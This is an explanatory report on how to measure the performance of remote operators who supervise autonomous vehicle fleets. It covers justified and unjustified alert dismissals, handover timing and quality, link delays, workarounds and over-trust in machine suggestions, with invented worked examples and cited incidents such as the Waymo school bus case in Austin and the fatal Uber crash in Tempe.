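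Bogg and Birrell think people feel pressure to do something about a stationary vehicle, and that the amber border reassured them that the vehicle had registered the stop. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). But participants had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was moving, so a green border around a stationary vehicle may have looked like a fault, in which case intervening was sensible. The missing alert always came in a vehicle's last event, so the order of events may also have had an effect.

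Most of the unnecessary interventions (54%) happened while passengers were getting in or out. Participants could not see how the boarding was going, and some suggested an extra camera view or message. That would give operators better information rather than just change how willing they are to act.

The vehicle's text message had the strongest influence on whether participants intervened. When it contained a request for help, they intervened 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when all is well and send no message when it is uncertain. This would work only if the vehicle can assess its own situation correctly. If it doesn't, it might report that all is well when the operator needs to intervene.

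### Ignored alerts and justified dismissals

An operator ignores an alert when they close it or leave it unanswered without examining it enough to know whether it needs action. In a justified dismissal, the operator examines the alert and has good reason to do nothing. The log may show the same click in both cases.

A high dismissal rate is weak evidence of carelessness. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of pop-up alerts, but if only 2% of alerts are real, an operator who judges every alert correctly dismisses 98%. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several legitimate reasons for overriding an alert, such as a duplicate message or a known exception, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

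Researchers seldom check which dismissals were justified. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. In one study it cites, drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides, so a hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would not have put them first.

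Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it is a sensible starting point for a fleet. They also suggest comparing types of alert. If operators dismiss every type about equally often, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If the problem is limited to one type, its message may be badly designed.

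A company can find the unjustified dismissals by taking a random sample of dismissed alerts each month and having reviewers judge them. It has to save the video and messages the operator had at the time. An emergency department in Korea could not judge its overrides because its database held neither the reasons for them nor their outcomes, according to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*.

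The reviewers should not know how the operator responded or what happened next, because a dismissal can look foolish once they know that a crash followed. Mixing in alerts that operators acted on makes the response harder to guess. Two reviewers should judge each alert separately. The company should review a larger share of the most dangerous types of alert, since a small random sample may contain none of them.

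Suppose the invented company's operators dismiss 5,000 alerts in a month, and reviewers examine a random sample of 200 and judge that ten needed action. The estimated rate of wrong dismissals is 5%, or 250 in the month, but with a sample this size the true number could plausibly be from about 125 to 450.

The company then checks how operators handled the same 200 alerts. They closed seven of the ten wrongly dismissed alerts before the video had loaded, so they probably ignored those. They studied the other three for at least 15 seconds, which suggests errors of judgement. Operators also closed 40 of the 190 harmless alerts before the video had loaded, and were right only because most alerts are false. In total, they probably ignored 47 of the 200 alerts, but a search for bad outcomes would have found only seven of them.

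### The Austin school bus

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it.

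Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car drove past in the lane to the Waymo car's right before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car and a car behind it then passed the bus. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

Only checking the answer itself, as in Claim B, would have caught the error. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include how long the assistant took to answer or what the video showed, and either could help explain the answer. The assistant may have missed the lights or stop arms, answered out of habit, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

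The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because it combines two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one but its signals are off. The logged answer is the same for both mistakes, but operators need help recognising buses to avoid the first and a clearer view of the lights to avoid the second.

Waymo had already fixed a different cause of similar incidents. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes software that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025. A car running this software could stop for a school bus, then classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update corrected a software fault, but in January the car moved because a person had given it the wrong answer.

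The NTSB is still investigating and has added another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and noted that its recommendations would not be binding.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents that prompted NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into the software fix happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. These totals do not separate errors by the software from errors by the assistants, so they cannot show which kind Waymo most needs to fix.

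Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a car pass.

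A company with a similar prompt could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing. It could also require a second assistant to confirm any answer that would send a car past a possible school bus. The second check would delay the car by a few seconds if the first assistant was right.

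## Measuring the quality of handovers

In a handover, control or responsibility passes from the machine to the operator, from the operator back to the machine, or from one operator to another. A remote assistant who answers a prompt is not taking a handover, because the vehicle keeps driving itself. Under Claim C of the invented fleet's safety case, at least 99% of handovers from vehicle to operator must be complete within 20 seconds of the operator taking the call.

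Suppose one of the invented vans reaches a fallen tree and cannot find a permitted way around it. It stops and requests a human driver.

| What happens (invented example) | Seconds since the call |
|---|---|
| The van sends the call | 0 |
| The call appears in the control room, after the link delay | 0.3 |
| An operator notices the call and takes it | 4 |
| The operator's hands are on the controls | 6 |
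| The operator has built up a picture of the scene from the cameras | 11 |
| The operator has decided on a way round | 13 |
| The operator gives the first deliberate command | 14 |
| The van is moving steadily, with no further corrections | 19 |

On a busy shift, the wait for a free operator adds to this, and Claim A covers that wait. Besides affecting the call, the link delay means that the operator sees every picture slightly late and the van receives every command slightly late.

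### When the clock starts and stops

This handover lasted two seconds if we count from when the operator took the call to when their hands were on the controls, ten if we count to the first command, and 15 if we count to steady driving. Claim C does not define "complete", so the company could choose any of these figures.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that ask their driver to take over. An international standard defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some measure to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, while others measure to the first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Liang and colleagues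 chose the later point, partly because drivers seem to return their hands to the wheel largely by reflex, in much the same time whatever the situation.

The start can be unclear too. In their meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) left out experiments in which the obstacle came into view before the request, because drivers could have been reacting to either. A remote operator who has already noticed a stationary van on the fleet map has a similar head start.

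For Claim C, timing should probably stop at the operator's first deliberate command, with a separate measure of how steadily the van then drives. The right command may be to stay put, for example while a pedestrian crosses, so the control screen needs a "hold" button that also stops the timing. Without one, the company would favour operators who set off too soon.

### Take-over times in driving simulators

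Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Some of this variation has clear causes. In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had a larger time budget, and 1.33 seconds longer when they were holding a device such as a phone. Drivers with more time may use it to check their mirrors and sit properly, so a slower takeover is not necessarily worse.

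Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over. An operator who practises ten handovers in one morning will therefore probably respond faster in that session than on a quiet night when a call comes without warning.

Takeover times from real cars can be quite different. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds.

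None of these averages should serve as the time budget for a remote driver, who may never have seen the street before. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis is unsuitable for setting safe time budgets. They also point out that some experiments averaged only the times of drivers who responded, which makes drivers look faster than they were.

### Operators who start with no picture of the scene

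*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, disputes the assumption that a remote operator can simply replace a standby driver in the vehicle. According to the review, remote operators are less aware of the situation, have a heavier workload and are less able to intervene in time.

Giving remote drivers more lead time may improve handovers. In *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) had 47 people take over simulated vehicles in city traffic. He varied the lead time, the complexity of the scene and whether sensor data was overlaid on the video. Participants did worse on every measure in complex scenes, and extra lead time helped most in those scenes. The sensor data also helped.

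If a van detects roadworks 200 metres ahead, it might therefore be better for it to call the operator before it reaches them and show the approach. But this evidence comes from a master's thesis based on a simulator, so a company should test the idea with its own operators before deciding how many seconds of warning to give.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte et al., 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified situations. On conventional merchant ships, survey results suggest that operators may need minutes to respond and regain awareness, including the walk to the controls. The paper also cites a study in which operators performed worse with three vessels than with one, and in which the time available to respond (20 or 60 seconds) affected how well they took over.

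Christensen and colleagues tested handovers in five harbour sessions with a real vessel. Each time, they manually triggered an alert near a flag warning of divers. An AI model took about 30 seconds to choose a cautious manoeuvre, which the vessel carried out until an operator on shore took over with a joystick and steered it to the dock. The operators thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards.

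The sessions suggested that the display should always show clearly who is in control. Operators had to divide their attention between the map and the camera view, and asked for hazards to be marked on the video. They preferred short messages to dense text, and would have felt more confident if they had known when the system last detected the hazard. These ideas are sensible for a control room to try, but five sessions with a single scenario cannot establish how long handovers normally take or whether a better display would make them safer.

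### Why an average of nine seconds can fail Claim C

Take-over times are usually lopsided, with most of them fairly short and a few very long. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, often describes this shape well. Suppose the invented company's handovers have a median of 8 seconds and a log standard deviation, which measures their spread, of 0.5. The mean is

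8 × e^(0.5²/2) = 9.1 seconds.

To find the share that take longer than 20 seconds, the company calculates how far the limit lies above the median on the logarithmic scale:

ln(20/8) / 0.5 = 1.83 standard deviations.

About 3.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Claim C allows only 1%, so it fails even though the average handover takes less than half the permitted time. In a month with 300 handovers, about ten would be late, but the claim allows only three.

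The average hides this because the quick handovers vastly outnumber the slow ones. A single 30-second handover among 300 raises the mean by only 0.07 seconds. Three control rooms could have the same mean and very different numbers of late handovers:

| Invented control room | Mean | Median | Log standard deviation | Over 20 seconds | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9.1 s | 8.7 s | 0.3 | 0.3% | Holds |
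| Central | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 0.5 | 3.3% | Fails |
| South | 9.1 s | 7.1 s | 0.7 | 6.9% | Fails |

The median is even more misleading here. South has the quickest typical handover and the most late ones.

Central could meet Claim C by making everyone faster, bringing the median down from 8 seconds to about 6.2. Alternatively, it could keep the median and reduce the log standard deviation to 0.39, which would lower the mean by less than half a second. The second option may well be easier, because the slow handovers might share a cause, such as a type of van whose video loads slowly.

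The company should still count its late handovers directly, since real times may not fit the curve, especially at the slow end. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so a rising average is worth investigating. But they warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and an average is a poor guide to those.

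Unfinished handovers have no completion time, so they can easily be left out of the statistics. Suppose operators complete 290 of 300 handovers on time, complete two late and abandon eight. Claim C holds if the company excludes the abandoned handovers (99.3% on time), but not if it counts them as failures (96.7%).

A fixed limit also ignores differences between places. Sherry and Bashatah recommend comparing the time an operator takes to respond with the time available in the same situation, since both vary. They propose that fewer than 0.1% of responses should come too late.

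### Separating speed from quality

Suppose two operators each take over a van that has stopped beside a parked lorry. One sets off after six seconds, brakes hard for a cyclist who was hidden from the front camera, then steers back the other way. The other spends 16 seconds checking the side cameras, lets the cyclist pass and pulls out smoothly. Both meet Claim C, but ranking them by how quickly they set off would put the more dangerous handover first.

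Real drivers show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard, when they had little time or a heavy mental workload. They conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average take-over time.

Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of handover quality in the research but no generally accepted standard. A fleet operator could start by measuring five indicators.

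| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining safety margin | Shortest time to collision after the handover | Sudden braking can preserve it |
| Harshness | Peak braking and sideways acceleration | An emergency may require hard braking |
| Correctness of the first action | Reviewers judge the recording without seeing the outcome | More than one action may be right |
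| Second correction | Reversed steering or sudden braking within five seconds | A new hazard may have appeared |
| Operator's account of the scene | Questions during a simulator session | Stopping to ask interrupts the task |

Time to collision is how long it would take two road users to collide if neither changed speed or direction. If a van is 12 metres from a parked lorry and heading towards it at 3 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds.

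No single measure is enough to judge the quality of a handover. Liang and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a longer time to collision means a better takeover. A longer time indicates a lower risk of collision, but some researchers object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. A company that measures both the safety margin and the harshness of the driver's response can distinguish a driver who anticipated the hazard from one who reacted at the last moment.

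Asking operators what they understood of the scene can reveal a handover that went well by luck. In a simulator, the company can pause just after the operator's first command and ask, for example, what is behind a van and what the nearest pedestrian is likely to do. An operator who cannot answer may still have driven perfectly because nobody happened to be behind the van. Reviewers should also ask whether the handover was necessary, because people monitoring vehicles often intervened unnecessarily in Bogg and Birrell's experiment.

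Drivers also need time to drive well after their first command. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budget exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds. But in eight of the ten studies behind that figure, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer, so the six seconds partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. A very long budget can also make the handover worse, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

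The vans in the invented example are stationary when they call an operator, so setting off too soon is usually more dangerous than waiting a few more seconds. Claim C limits only the waiting time, so the company should add a claim about handover quality, such as a maximum share of handovers that need a second correction. It should also avoid rewarding operators for speed.

### The same delay in remote assistance and remote driving

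*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the link delays, in milliseconds, that seven companies reported in 2026.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
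| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for overseas staff | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

In remote driving, delay affects every movement. If a child steps into the road, the picture has to reach the driver and the braking command has to travel back. With Motional's figures, this round trip would take 380 milliseconds. A van remotely driven at 30 kilometres an hour would cover 3.2 metres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The driver may also steer too far because the van has not yet visibly responded to the first turn of the wheel.

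For a remote assistant advising a stationary car, the same 380 milliseconds adds less than 3% to a 15-second answer. The assistant's thinking time is the greater risk. If an assistant takes eight seconds to confirm that a crossing is clear, the car receives an answer based on a picture more than eight seconds old, so it has to check the crossing again before it moves. Zoox told the senator's office that its vehicles would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. For remote assistance, a company should record the age of the picture behind each answer as well as the network delay.

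The office also asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information in the Austin school bus case. An ordinary delay is unlikely to explain the error, because the bus was standing still and Waymo's average delay for US staff, such as this assistant, is 150 milliseconds. A picture would have had to be much older, or unclear, to mislead the assistant.

If Aurora's staff only give advice, Tesla's missing figures matter more than Aurora's, because Tesla lets its remote operators drive cars at up to 10 miles per hour. The senator's office says research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The low speed helps, but a car at 10 miles per hour still travels 1.3 metres in that time. According to the office, neither research nor federal standards have identified a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance.

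Even for remote driving, researchers do not agree on a limit for delay. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) describes studies in which performance suffered above 170 milliseconds, and others in which researchers considered 300 milliseconds manageable for skilled operators or 500 acceptable for simple tasks at low speed. Continuous driving seems to be impossible above 700 milliseconds. Some of these figures may be for the round trip, so they may not be directly comparable with the one-way delays in the table.

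Operators may not notice when the delay gets worse. Jernberg and Andersson analysed three simulator experiments with 114 participants, 88 of whom did not know that the researchers were changing the delay. Only three of the 88 said they suspected it. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or oversensitive steering. Most coped with total delays of up to 289 milliseconds, but they drove the same course repeatedly and learned where the hazards were, so practice may have hidden some of the effect.

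A control room should therefore measure the delay continuously, show it to the operator and stop remote driving when it exceeds the limit. An average is not enough here either, because May Mobility's worst-case delay is at least three and a half times its average, and a van could meet a cyclist when the delay is longest.

### Returning control and changing shifts

Once the operator has driven the hypothetical van around the fallen tree, the van has to take over again. The operator stops on a clear stretch of road and offers control back. The van checks that it can determine its position and plan a route, then accepts or refuses. The screen confirms whether the operator or the van is driving, and if the van has accepted, the operator watches it set off.

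If the operator wrongly believes that the van has accepted control, nobody is driving. The van could also accept, return to its original route and head back to the tree. To detect such problems, the company can record how often vans refuse control, how long operators take to notice a refusal, and how often a van calls for help again within two minutes of taking over. Repeat calls may rise when the queue is long, because operators then have a reason to return control early. Christensen and colleagues recommend a prominent message whenever control changes hands, which would help whether the van or the operator is taking over.

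At a change of shift, responsibility for the vehicles passes to another person while they keep operating. Experiments on takeover time do not cover this kind of handover, so a company has to develop its own measures. An outgoing operator may know that one van's side camera keeps fogging up, or that a colleague has promised the fire service to keep a street clear, but neither fact is in the request queue. A written log can also omit the most important point, as the log from the captain of the aircraft's previous flight did before the Lion Air crash.

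A useful test is to have the outgoing operator write down every unresolved problem, then ask the incoming operator which vehicles need attention, why, and what to do next. A supervisor compares the two accounts before the outgoing operator leaves. An incoming operator who knows about nine out of ten problems scores 90%, but the missed one could involve a promise to the fire service. The company should therefore look at which problems were missed as well as how many. It should also check that every open case has a named owner after the handover.

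Late pickups and wrong answers in the first half-hour of a shift may indicate further problems with the handover. But if everyone starts at 7 a.m., heavier traffic could also cause them. Staggered starting times make the comparison fairer and ensure that somebody in the room always knows what happened in the previous hour.

### UN rules on transition demands

In vehicle regulations, a "transition demand" is a car's request for its driver to take over. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous help from the driver. According to a summary on Lexploria, a legal research service, the car must hand over control safely and be able to stop if the driver does not respond appropriately. The driver can override the system at any time.

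When the transition demand begins, the car must also switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something other than driving. This should help drivers look up, but it doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices delayed takeovers considerably. The regulation leaves drivers' behaviour to other rules.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (UN Regulation 185), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation says it relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer whose vehicle hands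 over to a person will therefore probably have to justify much of its approach with its own evidence.

The new regulation does address attention. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026) mentions a provision on whether a person is looking at the area relevant to driving. The regulation will not enter into force for countries that notify their disagreement in time, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

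Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving took effect on 1 March 2025, and the Federal Roads Office has since published a report on the minimum requirements for authorising remote driving. According to the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility (SAAM), the report covers how much network delay a remote driver can manage, how to filter out false alarms and which skills operators need.

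## Detecting workarounds and over-trust

Suppose the invented company's procedure requires a remote driver to check all four of a van's cameras before moving off, but in a third of logged handovers the driver never opens the rear camera. The rear picture takes 12 seconds to load, and Claim C allows only 20 seconds for the whole handover. A driver who needs 10 seconds for everything else cannot wait for the picture and still meet the limit. A supervisor who doesn't know about the delay might conclude that these drivers are careless.

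A workaround is a way of doing a job that departs from the prescribed procedure. Here, the skipped check shows that the company has set two requirements that nobody can meet at the same time. Other workarounds may point to a function the software lacks or a step that operators have no time for. Skipping the check is still dangerous because somebody may be standing behind the van, so the company has to address both the risk and its cause.

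### What nurses did with barcode scanners

In many hospitals, nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on each medicine before giving it. The software warns them if the two do not match the prescription. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines how staff at five US hospitals used such systems between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and managers, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong, and studied a month of logs from four hospitals.

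The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, they recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they did something the procedure did not allow. For example, some nurses attached spare copies of patients' barcodes to door frames or their own belts so that they could scan them without going to the bedside.

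The researchers also found 31 probable causes, most of which had little to do with carelessness.

| Type of cause | Number of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery dies |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods |
| Organisation | 12 | The medicine has no readable barcode |
| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep |
| Surroundings | 3 | Noise drowns out the scanner's alarm |

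Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the roughly 308,000 medicines in the logs and for 4.2% of patient checks. In 24,620 of the 31,772 medicine overrides, the recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan. Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure how often workarounds occur. A nurse who scans a spare barcode on a door frame does not need an override, and the log records a normal scan. The logs provided evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround, while observation provided it for 13.

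The nurses knew researchers were watching them, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. The study also did not measure harm, so it cannot establish which workarounds injured patients. The scanners were useful despite the workarounds. Over a year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were about to do after 23,828 mismatch warnings.

### Finding workarounds in a control room

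A company can start by writing each procedure as a list of events that should appear in the log, then search for cases where an event is missing, out of order or implausibly quick. In the invented control room, this would catch the unopened rear cameras and any case an operator closed before the van had moved, but not an operator who opens all four views and looks at only one.

Somebody therefore has to sit with operators, including at night and when the queue is long. A Dutch study of barcode scanning in four hospitals, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used disguised observation, which should reduce people's tendency to behave better for an observer.

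Control room operators who discover they were secretly watched might stop reporting problems. It is probably better to observe them openly, then check whether the logs differ on days when nobody was watching.

Interviews can uncover the reasons. Interviewers can ask, for example, what a new colleague has to learn that is not in the manual. Koppel and colleagues found that hospital staff often reported persistent workarounds and that committees discussed them routinely, so asking staff may be enough to find them.

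Operators will volunteer this information only if they will not lose their jobs for it. The company can promise not to discipline anyone for a departure from procedure that they report themselves, apart from a short, published list of exceptions such as working while drunk. It should also tell people what it changed as a result, or they will have little reason to report again. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it may rise when operators start to trust the scheme.

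### Choosing a response

Once the company knows why people use a workaround, it can choose one of four responses. The table applies them to causes from the barcode study and to invented cases from the fleet.

| Response | When it fits | Hospital example | Invented fleet example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the tool | The equipment makes the procedure impractical | The computer cart does not fit in the patient's room, so the nurse cannot see its alarm | The rear camera loads too slowly |
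| Change the procedure | The rule does not suit the situation | Bringing a scanner into an isolation room would contaminate it | Operators must phone a supervisor before passing any parked lorry |
| Retrain | The person could follow the rule but does not know how or why | A nurse does not know which of several barcodes to scan | A new operator does not know about the "hold" button |
| Accept and document | Following the rule would do more harm in rare cases | A patient needs a medicine urgently | An operator skips a form to clear the road for an ambulance |

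If experienced operators on every shift skip the same step, they probably already know the rule. Retraining them is cheap and requires no equipment changes, but it may not solve the problem. Koppel and colleagues argue that repeating rules or adding new ones may not reduce workarounds, and that following the procedure should nearly always be easier than avoiding it. When it is not easier, they recommend explaining the safety reasons and coaching staff rather than punishing them.

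A workaround can have several causes. Koppel and colleagues linked giving a medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes they identified, so staff at a hospital that replaced its batteries could still skip the scan. The company should check the logs again after each fix. If it accepts a workaround, it should record who may use it, in what circumstances and until when, and check whether any claim in the safety case relied on the skipped step.

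### Comparing reliance with reliability

One cause of workarounds in the barcode study was confidence in the scanner. Some staff did not check the medicine's name and dose by eye because they relied on the scanner to catch mistakes. Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants, so whether these staff over-trusted the scanner depends partly on how many mistakes it missed. A company therefore cannot detect over-trust by studying the operator alone.

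Suppose the invented vans suggest ways around obstacles, and operators accept or reject each suggestion. Reviewers find that 99% of suggestions are right in daylight but only 85% on wet nights. If operators in both conditions accept 60% of suggestions without opening a second camera view, they are not adjusting their checks to the machine's reliability and may well be over-trusting it on wet nights.

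*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that over-reliance can cause: following incorrect advice and missing a problem that the machine did not flag. People can also rely on a machine too little, often because of false alarms. A company therefore needs two rates:

wrong acceptance = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

wrong rejection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

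The company has to look at both wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, because an operator who rejected everything would score perfectly on wrong acceptance. Suppose three operators each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| Invented operator | All suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 950 (0%) |
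| Ben | 95% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 950 (4.7%) |
| Cara | 88% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 75 of 950 (7.9%) |

Ana and Ben have the same overall acceptance rate, but Ana catches every wrong suggestion and Ben misses nearly all of them. The overall rate also rises when the machine improves, even if operators check as carefully as before. The company can calculate sensitivity (d′) as it does for alerts by treating the rejection of a wrong suggestion as acting on a real alert. Ben's sensitivity is about 0.4 and Cara's is about 2.7, so Ben can barely tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, or is not checking them.

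To calculate these rates, the company has to know which suggestions were wrong. Reviewers can judge a random sample, as they do for dismissed alerts, and planted tests can add more wrong suggestions. Neither rate covers problems the van never flagged, because the operator had nothing to accept or reject.

Asking operators how much they trust the machine is not enough to detect over-trust. An operator who rates their trust at nine out of ten may be right if the machine is excellent. People also do not always behave as they say they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking evidence that software developers reviewed code differently from how they said they would.

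The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if they viewed AI more favourably or if a correction took extra effort. A survey of attitudes to AI may therefore help a company decide where to look for over-trust, and the company should make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

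In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

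The average does not show some of the harm. In the 48 instances where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35%). In the 171 instances where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the physician did not adopt the AI's answer 61 times (36%). Telling physicians to trust the AI less might reduce the first error but would probably increase the second.

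Physicians who thought at least one passage supported the AI's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. Chanda and colleagues think citations can make a wrong answer look well founded. However, the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. The numbers are also small, and the researchers did not test the same advice without citations.

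The physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, so people who see the machine's answer first may follow wrong advice more often. The invented company could do the same for a sample of requests by hiding the van's suggestion until the operator has answered, provided the van can safely wait.

Results from other medical experiments vary widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 19.8% of cases, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers in 45.5%, down from 82.3%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computational pathology, reports automation bias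 in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not significantly change how often the bias occurred, but seemed to make it more severe. The experiments differ in their tasks and in what they count as an error, so a company should not apply any of these figures to its own operators.

### The signs that Uber did not review

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in a case like this, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene.

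The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

A camera in the car had recorded where the operator was looking. But supervisors rarely reviewed such recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and Uber could not document how often they did so. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures attention to the road.

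The few reviews that Uber did carry out gave it reason to do more. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because most reviews followed a report, the figure of 18 gives no idea how common phone use was. Random reviews could have. If an operator used a phone on one trip in five, for example, ten randomly chosen recordings would include at least one such trip with a probability of

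1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

Uber encouraged operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but under its policy they could be dismissed for using a phone. This gave them a strong reason not to report phone use, although the NTSB did not establish whether fear of dismissal had discouraged reports. A second operator in the car might have noticed the phone and objected, but Uber had stopped using one in autumn 2017.

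The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The recordings cannot show whether she over-trusted the car, was bored or would have watched the show anyway. TRL similarly found that logs may not reveal an operator's reasons. Uber could have seen that she was not watching the road without knowing why, but it would have needed the reason to choose a remedy.

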